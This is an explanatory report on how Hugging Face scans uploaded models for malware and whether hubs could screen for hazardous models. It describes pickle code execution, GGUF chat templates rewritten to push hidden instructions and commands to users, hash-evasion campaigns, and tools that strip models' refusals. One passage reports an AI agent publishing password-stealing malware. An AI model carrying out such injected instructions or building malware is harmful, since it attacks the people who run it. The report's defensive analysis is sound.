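# Automated scanning of uploads on model hubs, and whether it could screen for hazardous models

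## What model hubs host and what a scan can look for

A model hub is a website where users upload AI models for other people to download. Hugging Face runs the largest one. Developers use hubs much as programmers use public code libraries, because starting from a model that somebody else has trained costs far less than training one from scratch. As with code libraries, an upload can carry an attack, so Hugging Face automatically checks uploaded files for malicious code, using its own tools and those of security companies. Whether the same checks could also identify models that are dangerous because of the help they can give depends on what a hub hosts and what a scan can read from it.

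### Repositories, commits and weights

Each project on a hub has a repository, a folder holding the model files, some settings, often a little code, and a description that Hugging Face calls a model card. Hugging Face's *Repositories* explains that its hub builds these folders on Git, the version-control system programmers use for source code. Git records each saved change as a commit, which can add, replace or delete any file, so a repository that was clean may later hold something different.

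The largest files hold the weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, in blocks called tensors. Software combines the weights with a user's input to compute an output. Hugging Face's *Xet*, which describes the hub's storage system, puts typical model and dataset files in the range of gigabytes and above, with a few in the terabytes. These files are binary, so a person who opens one sees no readable text. A reviewer can read a suspicious forty-line script in a few minutes, but nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its ten billion weights.

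Hugging Face passed three million public model repositories in 2026. The security researcher Düzgün (2026) counted 3,273,389 on 26 November, in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. Four weeks earlier, the counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page stood at 3,192,960, and its documentation gives a figure of over three million. The two exact counts imply growth of roughly 2,800 repositories a day. That is close to the pace between January and July, when the total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese press summary of Hugging Face's summer report. Düzgün's count therefore looks sound.

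Models are only part of what users upload. The hub's autumn review, Reynolds (2026), *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, appeared on 30 November. According to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), the platform gained about two million repositories in the first ten months of the year. That figure must include datasets and Spaces (small web apps, many of which run models), since the model count rose by far less. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories.

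In the summer figures that 华尔街见闻 reports, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and 1.5% of model repositories, about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Scanning only those repositories would protect nearly everyone against malware, but it would do less against hazardous models, because a single download by the wrong person may be enough to cause harm.

### Three file formats, and why opening one of them can run code

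Most of the security trouble on hubs comes from pickle, Python's built-in way of saving an object to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries out those instructions when it opens the file. Many of them only recreate a number or a piece of text. Others import a Python function by name and call it. LWN, a news site that covers Linux and free software, gives a harmless example whose only effect is a greeting on the screen. Slightly shortened, it runs like this:

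| Instruction in the file | What Python does when it opens the file |
|---|---|
| GLOBAL, with the name `os system` | Fetches the function that runs operating-system commands |
| STRING, with the text `echo hello world` | Sets aside a piece of text |
| TUPLE | Packs that text up as the function's input |
| REDUCE | Calls the function, and the computer prints "hello world" |
| STOP | Finishes |

The user in this example only opened a file. If the file's author replaces the greeting with a command that downloads and starts a program, the same steps install malware. A pickle cannot contain new functions and can only name ones that already exist on the user's computer, but this is a weak limit. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* gets around it with a pickle that names `exec`, a standard function that runs any Python code supplied as text. When opened, this pickle prints a taunt and then loads the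 data the user wanted, so without the taunt the user would have had no reason to suspect anything.

Harmless files use the same mechanism. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a machine-learning library can register a function that reads the weights back into a tensor, which Python calls every time someone opens the model. A function call inside a pickle is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* documentation also notes that code in model weights is not always malicious, and adds that Keras, another common way of saving models, can be abused too.

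Pickle remains common. Among repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% held at least one pickle file and 21% offered the model only in that format. These shares may have changed, as the hub has grown a great deal since then, but monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising at the time.

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer replacement for pickle. A safetensors file holds weights and a short index of them, with no code to run. It is also hard to hide other data in the file, because Düzgün notes that the loading software rejects any file that the listed tensors do not fill exactly. Moving a model to safetensors does not always remove the danger, because many owners keep the old pickle file in the repository for users with older software.

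People can also defend themselves when they open a file. PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, has a restricted loader that permits only a short list of trusted functions. Of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined, 219 (15.4%) contained a model that this loader would not open. *SafePickle* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious pickles, distinguishes scanning, which inspects a file without running it, from safe loading, which opens the file and relies on the restrictions to work.

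The GGUF format was introduced in August 2023 for people who run models on their own machines. Hugging Face's *GGUF* documentation describes a single file that contains both the tensors and the information needed to use them, with support for compressed weights that take up much less memory. The file also contains the chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model receives. This program runs in a restricted environment, so it cannot easily attack the computer directly, but it can add instructions to the conversation that the user never sees.

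Düzgün found attackers on the hub combining this with a second weakness in how GGUF files are read. A GGUF file begins with a header and tables that give the position of every tensor, and the software that runs these files ignores anything stored after the last one. The campaign that Düzgün calls Mir2k used that space to hide a Windows program for remotely controlling the victim's computer. On 26 November 2026, after the files had been public for days, the attackers rewrote the chat templates so that the model would begin its answers with a command for the user to copy and run. That command unpacked the hidden program. A check on the day of upload would have found unexpected data after the last tensor but a harmless template, so the commit history matters as much as the first upload.

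### What someone might want to know about an upload

People who talk about "scanning models" may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers are largely independent of each other.

The malware question is whether an upload attacks the person who downloads it. It applies to every file in the repository, since an attacker does not need to alter the weights. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer reported, in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release. It copied the original's model card almost word for word and included a script that downloaded and ran password-stealing software on Windows. A scanner that read only the model files would have missed the script. The repository showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

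The identity question is whether the upload is a known model or a derivative of one. A derivative is a version made by training a model further (fine-tuning), merging it with another model, compressing it or otherwise altering it. The original is the base model, and the chain from a derivative back to its origins is its lineage. Qwen alone, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, has more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网. A repository's history is not enough to establish where a model came from, because any user can duplicate a public repository under a new name and owner almost instantly. According to Hugging Face's documentation, when the repository holds a model, the copy's whole history is squashed into one commit.

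Capability screening tests whether a model can give dangerous help, for instance with building a weapon or breaking into computers. How much that help matters depends on the user, since the same answer may be worth little to a trained chemist and a good deal to someone with no training. The danger also depends on how many people have the hardware to run the model. The models trending on the hub in late October 2026 ranged from 0.2 billion to 763 billion weights, and few people can run the largest. Compressing a model for local use reduces the hardware it needs, so a derivative that is slightly less capable than its base model may still make those abilities available to many more people.

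A file can pass every malware check and still be a hazardous model. The clearest example is an abliterated model, which somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. In safetensors format, such a model is a set of numbers with nothing to execute, so a malware scanner is right to pass it. On Hugging Face's list of trending models in late October, four of the thirty entries had "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, and two of those four showed more than 1.7 million downloads each. The names alone do not show that these models are dangerous, because removing refusals from a model that knows little chemistry does not teach it any. The hazard depends on what the base model could already do, so identifying the base model can help in assessing the altered model's capabilities.

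Conversely, the fake Privacy Filter was a serious threat to its users whatever the model inside it could do. Occasionally both concerns apply to the same file, as with Mir2k, which used uncensored models to carry its malware.

### Kinds of check, and how to measure their accuracy

A static scan reads a file without loading or running it, for example by checking an upload with an antivirus program or listing the functions that a pickle would import. A runtime scan loads or runs the model in isolation and watches what it does to the computer, such as opening a network connection or starting another program. It can catch an attack that a static scan could not recognise, but only if the attack is triggered during the test. One of the templates that Düzgün found stayed dormant until the user's message contained a particular phrase. Both kinds of scan look for malware and do not test a model's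 capabilities, which requires a tester to put questions to the model and judge its answers.

Exact hashes and fingerprints are the two tools for the identity question. An exact hash is a short code computed from a file's bytes. It takes little compute and almost never matches two different files by accident, so it is good at finding plain copies. It is also very easy to defeat, because changing any byte changes the hash. For example, Düzgün's cleaning tool rebuilds an infected GGUF file with its weights unchanged, so the same model now has a different hash. A fingerprint is a signature of the model itself, designed to stay recognisable after someone fine-tunes, compresses or otherwise alters the model.

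Scanners of every kind wrongly flag some uploads as possible problems. Hugging Face's pickle scanner marked some imports as suspicious in a language model from the flair library with over a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues had to read through the model's operations and the library's source code to establish that the model was harmless.

Three measures describe how often this happens. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a scanner flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems:

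precision = real problems flagged ÷ (real problems flagged + harmless items flagged)

The base rate is the share of all items that are real problems. The false-positive rate can differ greatly from the share of flags that are wrong, largely because of the base rate, though the two are easy to confuse.

Take 1,000 files, of which 100 are malicious, and a scanner that catches 90% of malicious files with a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the malicious files and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Precision is 90 ÷ 135, or about 67%, so two flags in three are right. Now suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 files are malicious and leave the scanner exactly as it was. It flags 18 malicious files and 49 harmless ones, and precision falls to 18 ÷ 67, about 27%. Nearly three flags in four are now false alarms. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of real problems that the scanner catches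 and *f* the false-positive rate:

precision = (*d* × *b*) ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Researchers usually test scanners on collections with many malicious files, because they need enough of them to measure a scanner's performance. Of the 336 models that Kellas and colleagues assembled, 84 were malicious, or one in four. Düzgün searched the whole hub for one family of attacks in one file format and found five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories. Including other kinds of malware would raise that share, but not close to one in four, so a scanner's precision on a test collection will not be the same on the hub.

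## How Hugging Face scans uploads now

Hugging Face starts a malware scan every time a user commits a change to a repository. According to its documentation page *Malware Scanning*, the scan covers every file, including the model card, settings, scripts and weights. Several outside companies also examine uploads, and the hub shows their results beside its own.

In March 2025 Hugging Face listed both commits and visits to a repository's page as triggers for a scan. It now lists only commits. The change may matter for older files, because an antivirus program recognises only the malware on its list on the day it runs, and Hugging Face gives no schedule for rescanning old files as the list grows. New partners scan the existing collection when they join. When the security company Protect AI began scanning, Hugging Face warned users that some models would have to wait for a result, because the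 hub already had over a million model repositories.

### From commit to badge

When a user commits files to Hugging Face, they enter a queue, and each scanner reads the ones it can handle. When a scan finishes, the page shows a badge beside the file, either "ok" or "infected". If the file is a pickle, a button also opens a list of the functions it imports. If any file is found unsafe, a message warns visitors to the repository. In *Not The Models You're Looking For*, researchers at the security company Checkmarx describe uploading their own malicious models, which the hub flagged as its documentation had led them to expect.

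A newly uploaded file may have no badge for the first few minutes. Hugging Face says a missing badge can mean that the file is waiting to be scanned, that the scan is running, or that the scan hit an error. The hub's pickle scanner reports a failed scan as a separate outcome, according to a copy of its instructions on Socket, a software-security site, but Hugging Face describes no badge for it. If an attacker's file crashes the scanner, visitors therefore can't tell from the missing badge that it isn't an ordinary new upload.

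Automated software can also do a lot in a few minutes. In November 2026 an AI agent published a fake language model containing a program that steals passwords and keys. The program ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after the upload, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which draws on research by the security company JFrog.

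Some commits carry a "Verified" badge, which means that the commit's digital signature matches a key on the author's profile. The badge does not come from a scan, and Hugging Face points out that a signature shows where a file came from but does not guarantee that the file is safe.

Hugging Face advises the owner of a flagged repository to remove the suspicious file, after which the repository appears as safe again. But deleting a file in a new Git commit leaves it in the earlier ones, so anyone who requests an older version of the repository may still receive the file unless the owner also clears the history.

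Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) lists three components of the scanning pipeline as of August that year: the antivirus program ClamAV, the pickle scanner picklescan, and TruffleHog, which searches for passwords and keys. Hugging Face added the other checks over the following fourteen months.

| Check | What it reads | What it returns | When it joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Every file | A match with known malware | By August 2024; Cisco extended it to model files in 2025 |
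| picklescan | Pickle files | The functions the file imports, with suspicious ones highlighted | By August 2024 |
| TruffleHog | Files that may contain passwords or keys | An email to the owner | By August 2024; formal partnership in September 2024 |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Model files in public repositories | An alert and a public report | October 2024 |
| JFrog | Model files and their settings | An alert with an explanation | March 2025 |
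| VirusTotal | The file's hash only | Earlier verdicts on an identical file | October 2025 |

### ClamAV and picklescan

ClamAV, a free antivirus program maintained by the networking company Cisco, compares each file with a large set of signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, said in Cisco's 2025 announcement that the hub had used ClamAV "for a few years".

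For most of that time ClamAV did little against malicious pickles, because an attacker can write a new one in a few lines, and it may contain nothing that antivirus analysts have seen before. Cisco set up a team called Foundation AI in April 2025, according to GIXtools' *Cisco teams with Hugging Face for AI model anti-malware*, and the team later extended ClamAV to detect code-execution risks in common model files, including .pt and .pkl files. Hugging Face's pickle documentation is out of date on this point and still warns that ClamAV does not cover these attacks. The extension consists of new signatures, which also work in older versions of ClamAV, and features added in version 1.5, which can identify a file as an AI model and apply rules written for models. Cisco now provides the scanning of every public file on the hub, and says that the check for these risks takes milliseconds.

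Picklescan is narrower than ClamAV. According to Hugging Face, Matthieu Maitre started the project, and Hugging Face developed it in partnership with Microsoft after finding that its own internal tool was much the same. The scanner uses a standard Python module to read a pickle's instructions one at a time without running them. When an instruction fetches a function, picklescan looks up the function's name on a list. In an example in the instructions on Socket's site, picklescan scans a test model named "totally-harmless-model", reports an import of `eval`, which runs Python code supplied as text, and counts one infected file.

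Picklescan would note that the pickle in the earlier example, which prints "hello world", fetches `os system`. It would do the same if the file instead ran a command to install malware, because it checks which functions a file fetches, not what the file does with them.

The check depends on a list that Karlo Zanki, a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs, describes in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* as a blacklist of dangerous functions. A blacklist misses any dangerous function that nobody has added to it, and Python libraries contain a great many functions. Hugging Face says it maintains its lists on a best-effort basis, does not audit Python packages, and cannot promise the check is foolproof.

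Hugging Face's documentation also proposes replacing the blacklist with a list of permitted imports and showing a warning for any file that imports anything else. This would catch functions that nobody had yet recognised as dangerous, but it would also flag harmless models that use an unusual library. PyTorch's restricted loader already works this way and has the same drawback. Hugging Face has kept the blacklist and shows visitors the full list of a file's imports, which is useful mainly to people who know what the functions do.

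### Guardian and JFrog

Picklescan reads only pickles, but other formats can run code too. JFrog (2025), in the post that launched its scanner on the hub, groups formats by when they can run code. Pickle-based files can run it when opened. TensorFlow and Keras files can run it either when opened or when the user queries the model. GGUF files and ONNX files, a format for moving models between software libraries, can run it only when the user queries the model. A scanner needs separate rules for each format.

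Guardian, Protect AI's scanner, covers several of these formats. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) lists four detection modules the company added in the first six months of the partnership. One looks for archives that write files to the user's disk during loading. Another checks Joblib, a pickle-based format, for suspicious code. The other two look for a backdoor built into a TensorFlow model's structure and for malicious code in a llamafile, a format that packages a model with the program that runs it. Guardian also unpacks archives inside other archives, since attackers use compression to hide code from simpler scanners.

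Many of Guardian's rules start with outside researchers. Protect AI's huntr programme pays people for reporting weaknesses, and it received more than 200 reports on model files in those six months. One concerned a flaw in Keras that let a model run code despite the library's security settings. Protect AI says Guardian was warning Hugging Face users about affected models before the flaw became public. That would be an advantage over writing a signature after an attack, though the company is describing its own product.

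JFrog, which sells tools for managing software packages, analyzes files in more depth. Its scanner extracts any code it finds in the model file and decompiles it, which means translating compiled code back into something readable. It then converts the code to a standard form that shows how each function is used, and dismisses the cases that look harmless.

One of JFrog's examples involves `getattr`, a standard Python function that fetches part of an object by name. A test file on the hub uses it to fetch the ordinary processing function of an image-recognition model. Other scanners marked the file as unsafe because `getattr` can also fetch `os.system`. JFrog's scanner checks what `getattr` is fetching, so it clears the file.

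Decompiling matters most for Keras files, which can include a Lambda layer, a part of the model that holds any Python function the author chooses. Keras compiles and encodes that function, so a search for suspicious names may find nothing. JFrog says existing tools therefore marked every model with such a layer as "suspicious", whatever the function did. Decompiling the code in one of those models revealed a command that opens the Windows calculator, a common stand-in for malware in demonstrations.

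Another of JFrog's cases shows a limit of checking one repository at a time. The model `zpbrent/transfo-xl` imported a function from the widely used transformers library, and the hub's scanners did not treat that function as dangerous. When a user opened the model, the function downloaded a second, malicious model from a different repository. JFrog says its scanner catches the import. All of these examples come from JFrog, so they show how its method works but are weaker evidence of how often it succeeds.

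Protect AI's Guardian and JFrog's scanner can give opposite results for the same file even when both are working correctly. Protect AI treats any file that can run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the code does, because an attacker can disguise a harmful script as a harmless one. JFrog clears code that it judges to be harmless, because people who see too many warnings stop reading them. Guardian may therefore flag a Keras model with a harmless Lambda layer that JFrog clears. JFrog's result can appear as a "JFrog Certified" checkmark, according to DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* (2025). Visitors need to know how the two policies differ to interpret the results on the page.

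The most useful feature of this system for screening hazardous models may be that it can add new scanners. Hugging Face redesigned its display of scan results when it added Guardian so that it could include more scanners, and it invites other companies to take part. Anyone who built a reliable test for hazardous models would already have a place to show the results. The existing scanners would not help much with the test itself, since their makers say they check files for code and known malware.

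### What the VirusTotal link does

On 22 October 2025, Hugging Face (2025) announced a collaboration with VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts on files from many antivirus programs. According to the announcement's summary, VirusTotal now continuously scans all of the hub's public model and dataset repositories, more than 2.2 million at the time, but the process Hugging Face goes on to describe is more limited.

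When somebody opens the page of a repository, folder or file, the hub looks up each file's hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analysed an identical file, the page shows whether it was clean or malicious, and may add details such as how many programs detected it or which attack campaign it belongs to. VirusTotal (2025) says the result links to its public report. Hugging Face sends no file contents, which protects users' privacy but means VirusTotal does not examine new files through this route. The page therefore shows no verdict for a file that nobody has submitted to VirusTotal before.

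Unlike a scan at the time of the commit, the lookup could identify a malicious file a week after upload, even if no scanner recognised it at first. VirusTotal's records grow as people submit files from elsewhere, and the hub repeats the lookup whenever someone visits the page.

Like any exact hash match, the lookup is easy to defeat by changing the file slightly. Early in 2026 the security company Bitdefender reported that attackers were using Hugging Face to distribute Android malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* reports that they produced a new version about every fifteen minutes, keeping the same functions but making small changes to defeat hash matching. The repository was about 29 days old and had more than 6,000 commits, or roughly one every seven minutes. VirusTotal would have had no existing record of each new version.

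VirusTotal's verdicts also overlap with the hub's other checks. VirusTotal collects ClamAV's results, among others, and said in October 2025 that it was adding support for picklescan. Clean results from ClamAV, picklescan and VirusTotal are therefore not necessarily three independent tests. Hugging Face has since described a wider partnership with Google that draws on VirusTotal and Google's security teams to protect models, datasets and Spaces.

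Hugging Face already checks files on its hub against a list that somebody else maintains. The same kind of lookup could find exact copies of models on a list of known hazardous ones, with little new technology on the hub's side, but it would miss every model derived from them.

### After a flag

Hugging Face says it responds to a flagged file on the hub with a notice on the repository, a message to users and advice to the owner. Its accounts of the pipeline include no step that automatically blocks downloads of flagged files. Hugging Face also keeps a fake malicious repository online so that people can see what the warnings look like.

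Hugging Face says it considered both banning the pickle format and doing nothing, and chose for the time being to allow pickle files but scan and label them. It has not ruled out ending support, but many people still use the format, often for low-risk work. Automatic blocking would also cut off users of legitimate models whenever a scanner was wrong. JFrog found that the hub had marked a legitimate model with three million downloads a month as suspicious.

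Companies can buy tools that block risky downloads, which the public hub does not do. Cisco sells a product that can stop staff from downloading models that may contain threats, and JFrog's Curation service blocks developers from downloading models from the hub that JFrog considers high-risk. Protect AI offers similar blocking to customers who pay for its Guardian product. An individual who downloads the same model from the hub gets only a warning, and has to notice it. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes that warning as a little tag beside the file and says that users have "little to no protection". Trail of Bits makes a competing scanner, so it has an interest in criticizing the hub's protection, but its description of the tag matches Hugging Face's own.

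Many downloads bypass the web page. Developers often fetch models with a command or from inside a program, where no badge appears unless the software requests it. According to a reply in the forum thread *Is there any way to get model scan results*, Hugging Face's programming interface can return the scan results for a repository's files if the user turns on an extra option, so a careful developer could check them before every download. In the Android campaign, an app on the victim's phone followed a link straight to the file on Hugging Face, so a warning on the repository page would not have reached the people at risk.

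Secrets scanning gives a rough idea of how much notifying owners achieves by itself. TruffleHog searches each upload for passwords and access keys, which people sometimes leave in their code by mistake, and tests whether each one still works with the service that issued it. If one does, Hugging Face emails the owner, according to its *Secrets Scanning*. The owner can switch these emails off. Hugging Face (2024) presented the tool as a way to help developers remove such leaks before they cause problems.

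Many leaks remain. Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, later searched every public dataset on the hub. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 different credentials that still worked, spread over 6,003 datasets. Some may date from before Hugging Face began scanning for them, and some may belong to people other than the uploader, who would never see the email. Yet a scanner can confirm a leaked credential with near certainty, and the fix is usually simple. A warning that a model might be hazardous would be harder to prove, and the model's owner might not want to act on it.

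Hugging Face removes repositories, but it does not automatically remove those that are flagged. In the November 2026 AI agent case, it disabled all thirteen repositories on the day they appeared, including one with a malicious model that had received no warning.

Removing a model from one hub does not remove copies on other hubs. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Ollama, which distributes models for people to run on their own computers, was still offering a copy of one of the five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün had found. Hugging Face had by then disabled all five. With a shared list of hashes, Ollama could have found the copy automatically if the file was identical to the original.

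## Three views of what a hub should screen for

Hugging Face's scanners look for attacks on the people who download files. People disagree about whether a hub should also look for models that could help a downloader attack somebody else. Critics of abliterated models think it should. Under a narrower proposal, hubs would check uploads only against a list of models that outside experts had already judged dangerous. Defenders of open models, whose weights anyone can download, want hubs to scan for malware and handle everything else when somebody complains.

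### Screening uploads for hazardous models

Hugging Face already scans every commit and could add a test for hazardous models to those scans. The upload is also the last point at which anyone can check a model, because a user who has the weights can run it offline on their own computer, where neither the developer nor the hub can see what they do with it.

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for the AI news site Transformer, reported that in July the hub held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", roughly one model repository in 450. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, put abliterated models alone at over 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024.

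These are counts of labels, which are a poor measure of danger. Uploaders choose their own tags, so the counts also miss altered models that aren't tagged. They do show that a hub could find thousands of altered models today by searching for a word. If the hub started removing those models, uploaders would stop using the word, and the hub would need a scanner.

Stokel-Walker found several models on Hugging Face whose makers promote them for offensive cyberattacks. The makers of one claim to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face removed one model marketed this way in October, but a month later the same uploader still had other models on the hub that lacked safeguards. The company did not answer questions about why it removed that model but left others up.

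Screening could still matter even though anyone can now remove a model's refusals at home, because people who could alter a model themselves may never bother. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report in the Irish Times, describes how FT journalists used a free tool called Heretic to strip the safeguards from a Meta model in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Stokel-Walker contrasts the determined criminal, who can do this alone, with the mass distribution of models that have already been altered. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told him that the result was "a natural magnet for the bad guys" and that somebody may need to talk to Hugging Face about it.

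Download figures give this argument some support. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. That is about 3,700 downloads per model. The ratio overstates the number of people downloading, since one user or program can download the same model repeatedly, and Weidmann's figure probably leaves out people who altered a model and kept it to themselves. Still, far more people seem to download a finished model than make one. Removing the finished copies would add a step for them, which might stop someone acting on impulse but would delay an organised group by only a few minutes.

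George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, is more worried about how capable open models have become. At a conference in Barcelona in November he said that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails", and he later told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". Kurtz, whose company sells protection against the attacks he describes, was overstating the case a little. The International AI Safety Report, a review commissioned by the British government, puts open models behind the best closed ones, though by less than a year, according to WXXI News. An ability that worries testers in a closed model this year could therefore be on a hub next year.

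A model with little hazardous knowledge may also do harm. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to bomb plots with cheerful approval, and that this could lead an isolated person further down a dark path. Capability screening could miss such models, because a model can encourage an attack while getting the chemistry wrong.

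There is less evidence of harm than these warnings suggest. After NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to US House members in April, the Republican congressman Andy Ogles spoke of people using them to "build weapons of mass destruction". The cases NPR collected were much smaller. One person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to somebody planning scam calls. NPR calls this evidence anecdotal, and better evidence would be hard to get because nobody can observe models that run on private computers.

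In these interviews, Woodward and Kurtz argued that a hub should not hand out such models freely, but neither asked for an automated scan. Their arguments support automated screening only if a scanner can pick out these models accurately enough, which is a separate claim.

### What NIST and the Partnership on AI ask of hubs

Two organisations have published advice on misuse that addresses hubs directly. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second public draft of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most of the draft concerns the companies that develop models. One short paragraph suggests that hubs adopt terms of service that reduce the risk of misuse, and set up systems for monitoring and reporting evidence of misuse so that they can enforce those terms.

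For details, NIST refers hubs to its recommendations for developers, which are the closest it comes to endorsing a scan. They suggest tiered detection, in which inexpensive automated methods search for misuse and people then check what they find. A screening pipeline would work much like this. But NIST is writing about what people do with a model, which a company can observe when it runs the model as an online service. A hub that offers downloads sees only the upload, the account behind it and the number of downloads. It could look for signs of intent, such as a model card that advertises ransomware, but it could not monitor use.

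Intent also matters in NIST's guidelines, which advise developers who release their weights to work with hubs "to address distributions that are intended to increase misuse". A model marketed for cyberattacks fits that description, but an uncensored model made for writing crime novels probably does not, even if it would answer the same questions. The guidelines cover only models with at least tens of billions of weights, which leaves out many of the small models that people run at home.

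The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the expanded advice for companies other than developers. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Groups with different aims could both be satisfied partly because the guidelines are voluntary.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, says in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) that hubs could set up a regular process for receiving, reviewing and acting on reports about models. Reviewers would read a model's documentation and check, among other things, whether it shows that the developer tested the model. Hubs could do this review before publication for models that meet certain criteria.

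The Partnership sees two difficulties with reviewing models before publication. Developers often update their work many times, and a hub that approves each upload might become a publisher rather than a neutral platform. A third difficulty is that uploaders can write whatever reviewers want to read, so a documentation review would catch people who advertise ransomware but miss those who describe the same model blandly.

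The Partnership accepts that a hub may have no way to monitor a model once it is available for download. It asks hubs to act on reports of abuse and to make harmful models harder to find, "particularly those modified or otherwise pre-configured to do harm". Hubs could warn or suspend an uploader, keep a model out of search results, or report a serious case to the authorities.

The Partnership gives the job of testing what models can do mainly to developers, with a supporting role for people who adapt models or build applications with them, and does not ask hubs to do it. It also expects developers to add fingerprints. This division of labour follows a workshop that the Partnership held with GitHub in April 2024. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), the report on that workshop, gives hubs the main responsibility for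 moderating the models they host. GitHub hosts models as well as code, so it had an interest in how much responsibility hosts would be given.

Srikumar and colleagues give removing an open model's safeguards as an example of intentional misuse. By that standard, making any of the 6,500 models in Transformer's count was already misuse. NIST's wording allows a different conclusion because it depends on the distributor's intent. A hub that wanted to follow both would still have to decide whether an abliterated model with no stated purpose breaks its rules.

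### Matching uploads against a list of dangerous models

Someone may agree that certain models are dangerous but doubt that a hub should judge which ones. Specialists could instead decide which models are dangerous, and the hub would check only whether an upload was one of those models or a derivative of one. No one quoted here has stated this position, but each part of this arrangement exists in some form.

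Judging whether a model is hazardous takes knowledge that a hub is unlikely to have. NIST points out that testing whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons may require scarce experts, and that some of the relevant information is closely guarded. Governments are better placed to do this, and some already test open models one at a time. NIST says its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from a Chinese company, in April 2026.

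The hub would then only have to decide whether an upload descends from a listed model. That question has a definite answer, and an uploader can dispute the hub's finding with evidence about how the model was made. Someone accused of uploading a "dangerous" model has a harder task, because showing that a model cannot help with something means ruling out every way of asking. Hubs could also share the list, just as a shared list of malware might have helped Ollama find its infected file.

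Hubs and developers already use lists in this way. Hugging Face looks up files on VirusTotal, and the Partnership on AI advises developers to compare their training data with databases of known child sexual abuse images, so they can remove matches without assessing each image from scratch.

The comparison with abuse images is limited, however, because those images are illegal wherever they turn up, so a match is enough reason to remove one. The same model that finds a weakness in a network may help an attacker break in or help the network's owner fix it. A match would therefore identify the model, but the hub would still have to decide what to do about it.

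A harder problem is what to put on the list. A list of only abliterated models would always be out of date, because anyone could make a new one from the same base model in minutes. If the list contained the base models instead, the hub would flag the developer's official release and every translation tool and customer-service assistant built on it. For a family as popular as Qwen, nearly all of those flags would concern people doing nothing wrong.

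One possible solution is to list the base models that have dangerous knowledge, then look more closely only at derivatives that no longer refuse harmful requests. This would bring back testing, but checking whether a model refuses a request is easier than testing its capabilities, such as whether its chemistry is right. Most derivatives would avoid the closer look because ordinary versions would keep their refusals. But fine-tuning can weaken refusals unintentionally, so some harmless projects would still get a closer look.

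The list would be manageable only if few organisations could train a model dangerous enough to be on it. In a submission to a US government consultation, Hugging Face (2024) argued that neither cost nor trade secrets were likely to keep the best models in the hands of their current developers. It cited a report that Databricks had trained a competitive model for $10 million, far less than earlier closed models had cost. If that argument is right, evaluators would have to keep assessing new base models as well as watching the known ones, and a hub would pass any model they had not yet assessed.

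Somebody would also have to run the list. A government agency's evaluation is advice and does not by itself oblige a hub to remove a model. If the agency belonged to one country and most of the models on its list came from another, developers might reasonably suspect commercial or political motives. Splitting the job relieves the hub of making the judgement, but people who disagree with it would then complain to the evaluators.

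### Scanning for attacks and acting on complaints

Weidmann thought that neither hubs nor large AI companies should make this judgement. He described an AI model as a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and told NPR that criminals use such models because of "what AI models are: namely, tools". He called the safeguards "censorship" and said that removing them "turns a model into an answering machine". On this view, whoever asks the question and acts on the answer is responsible for what follows.

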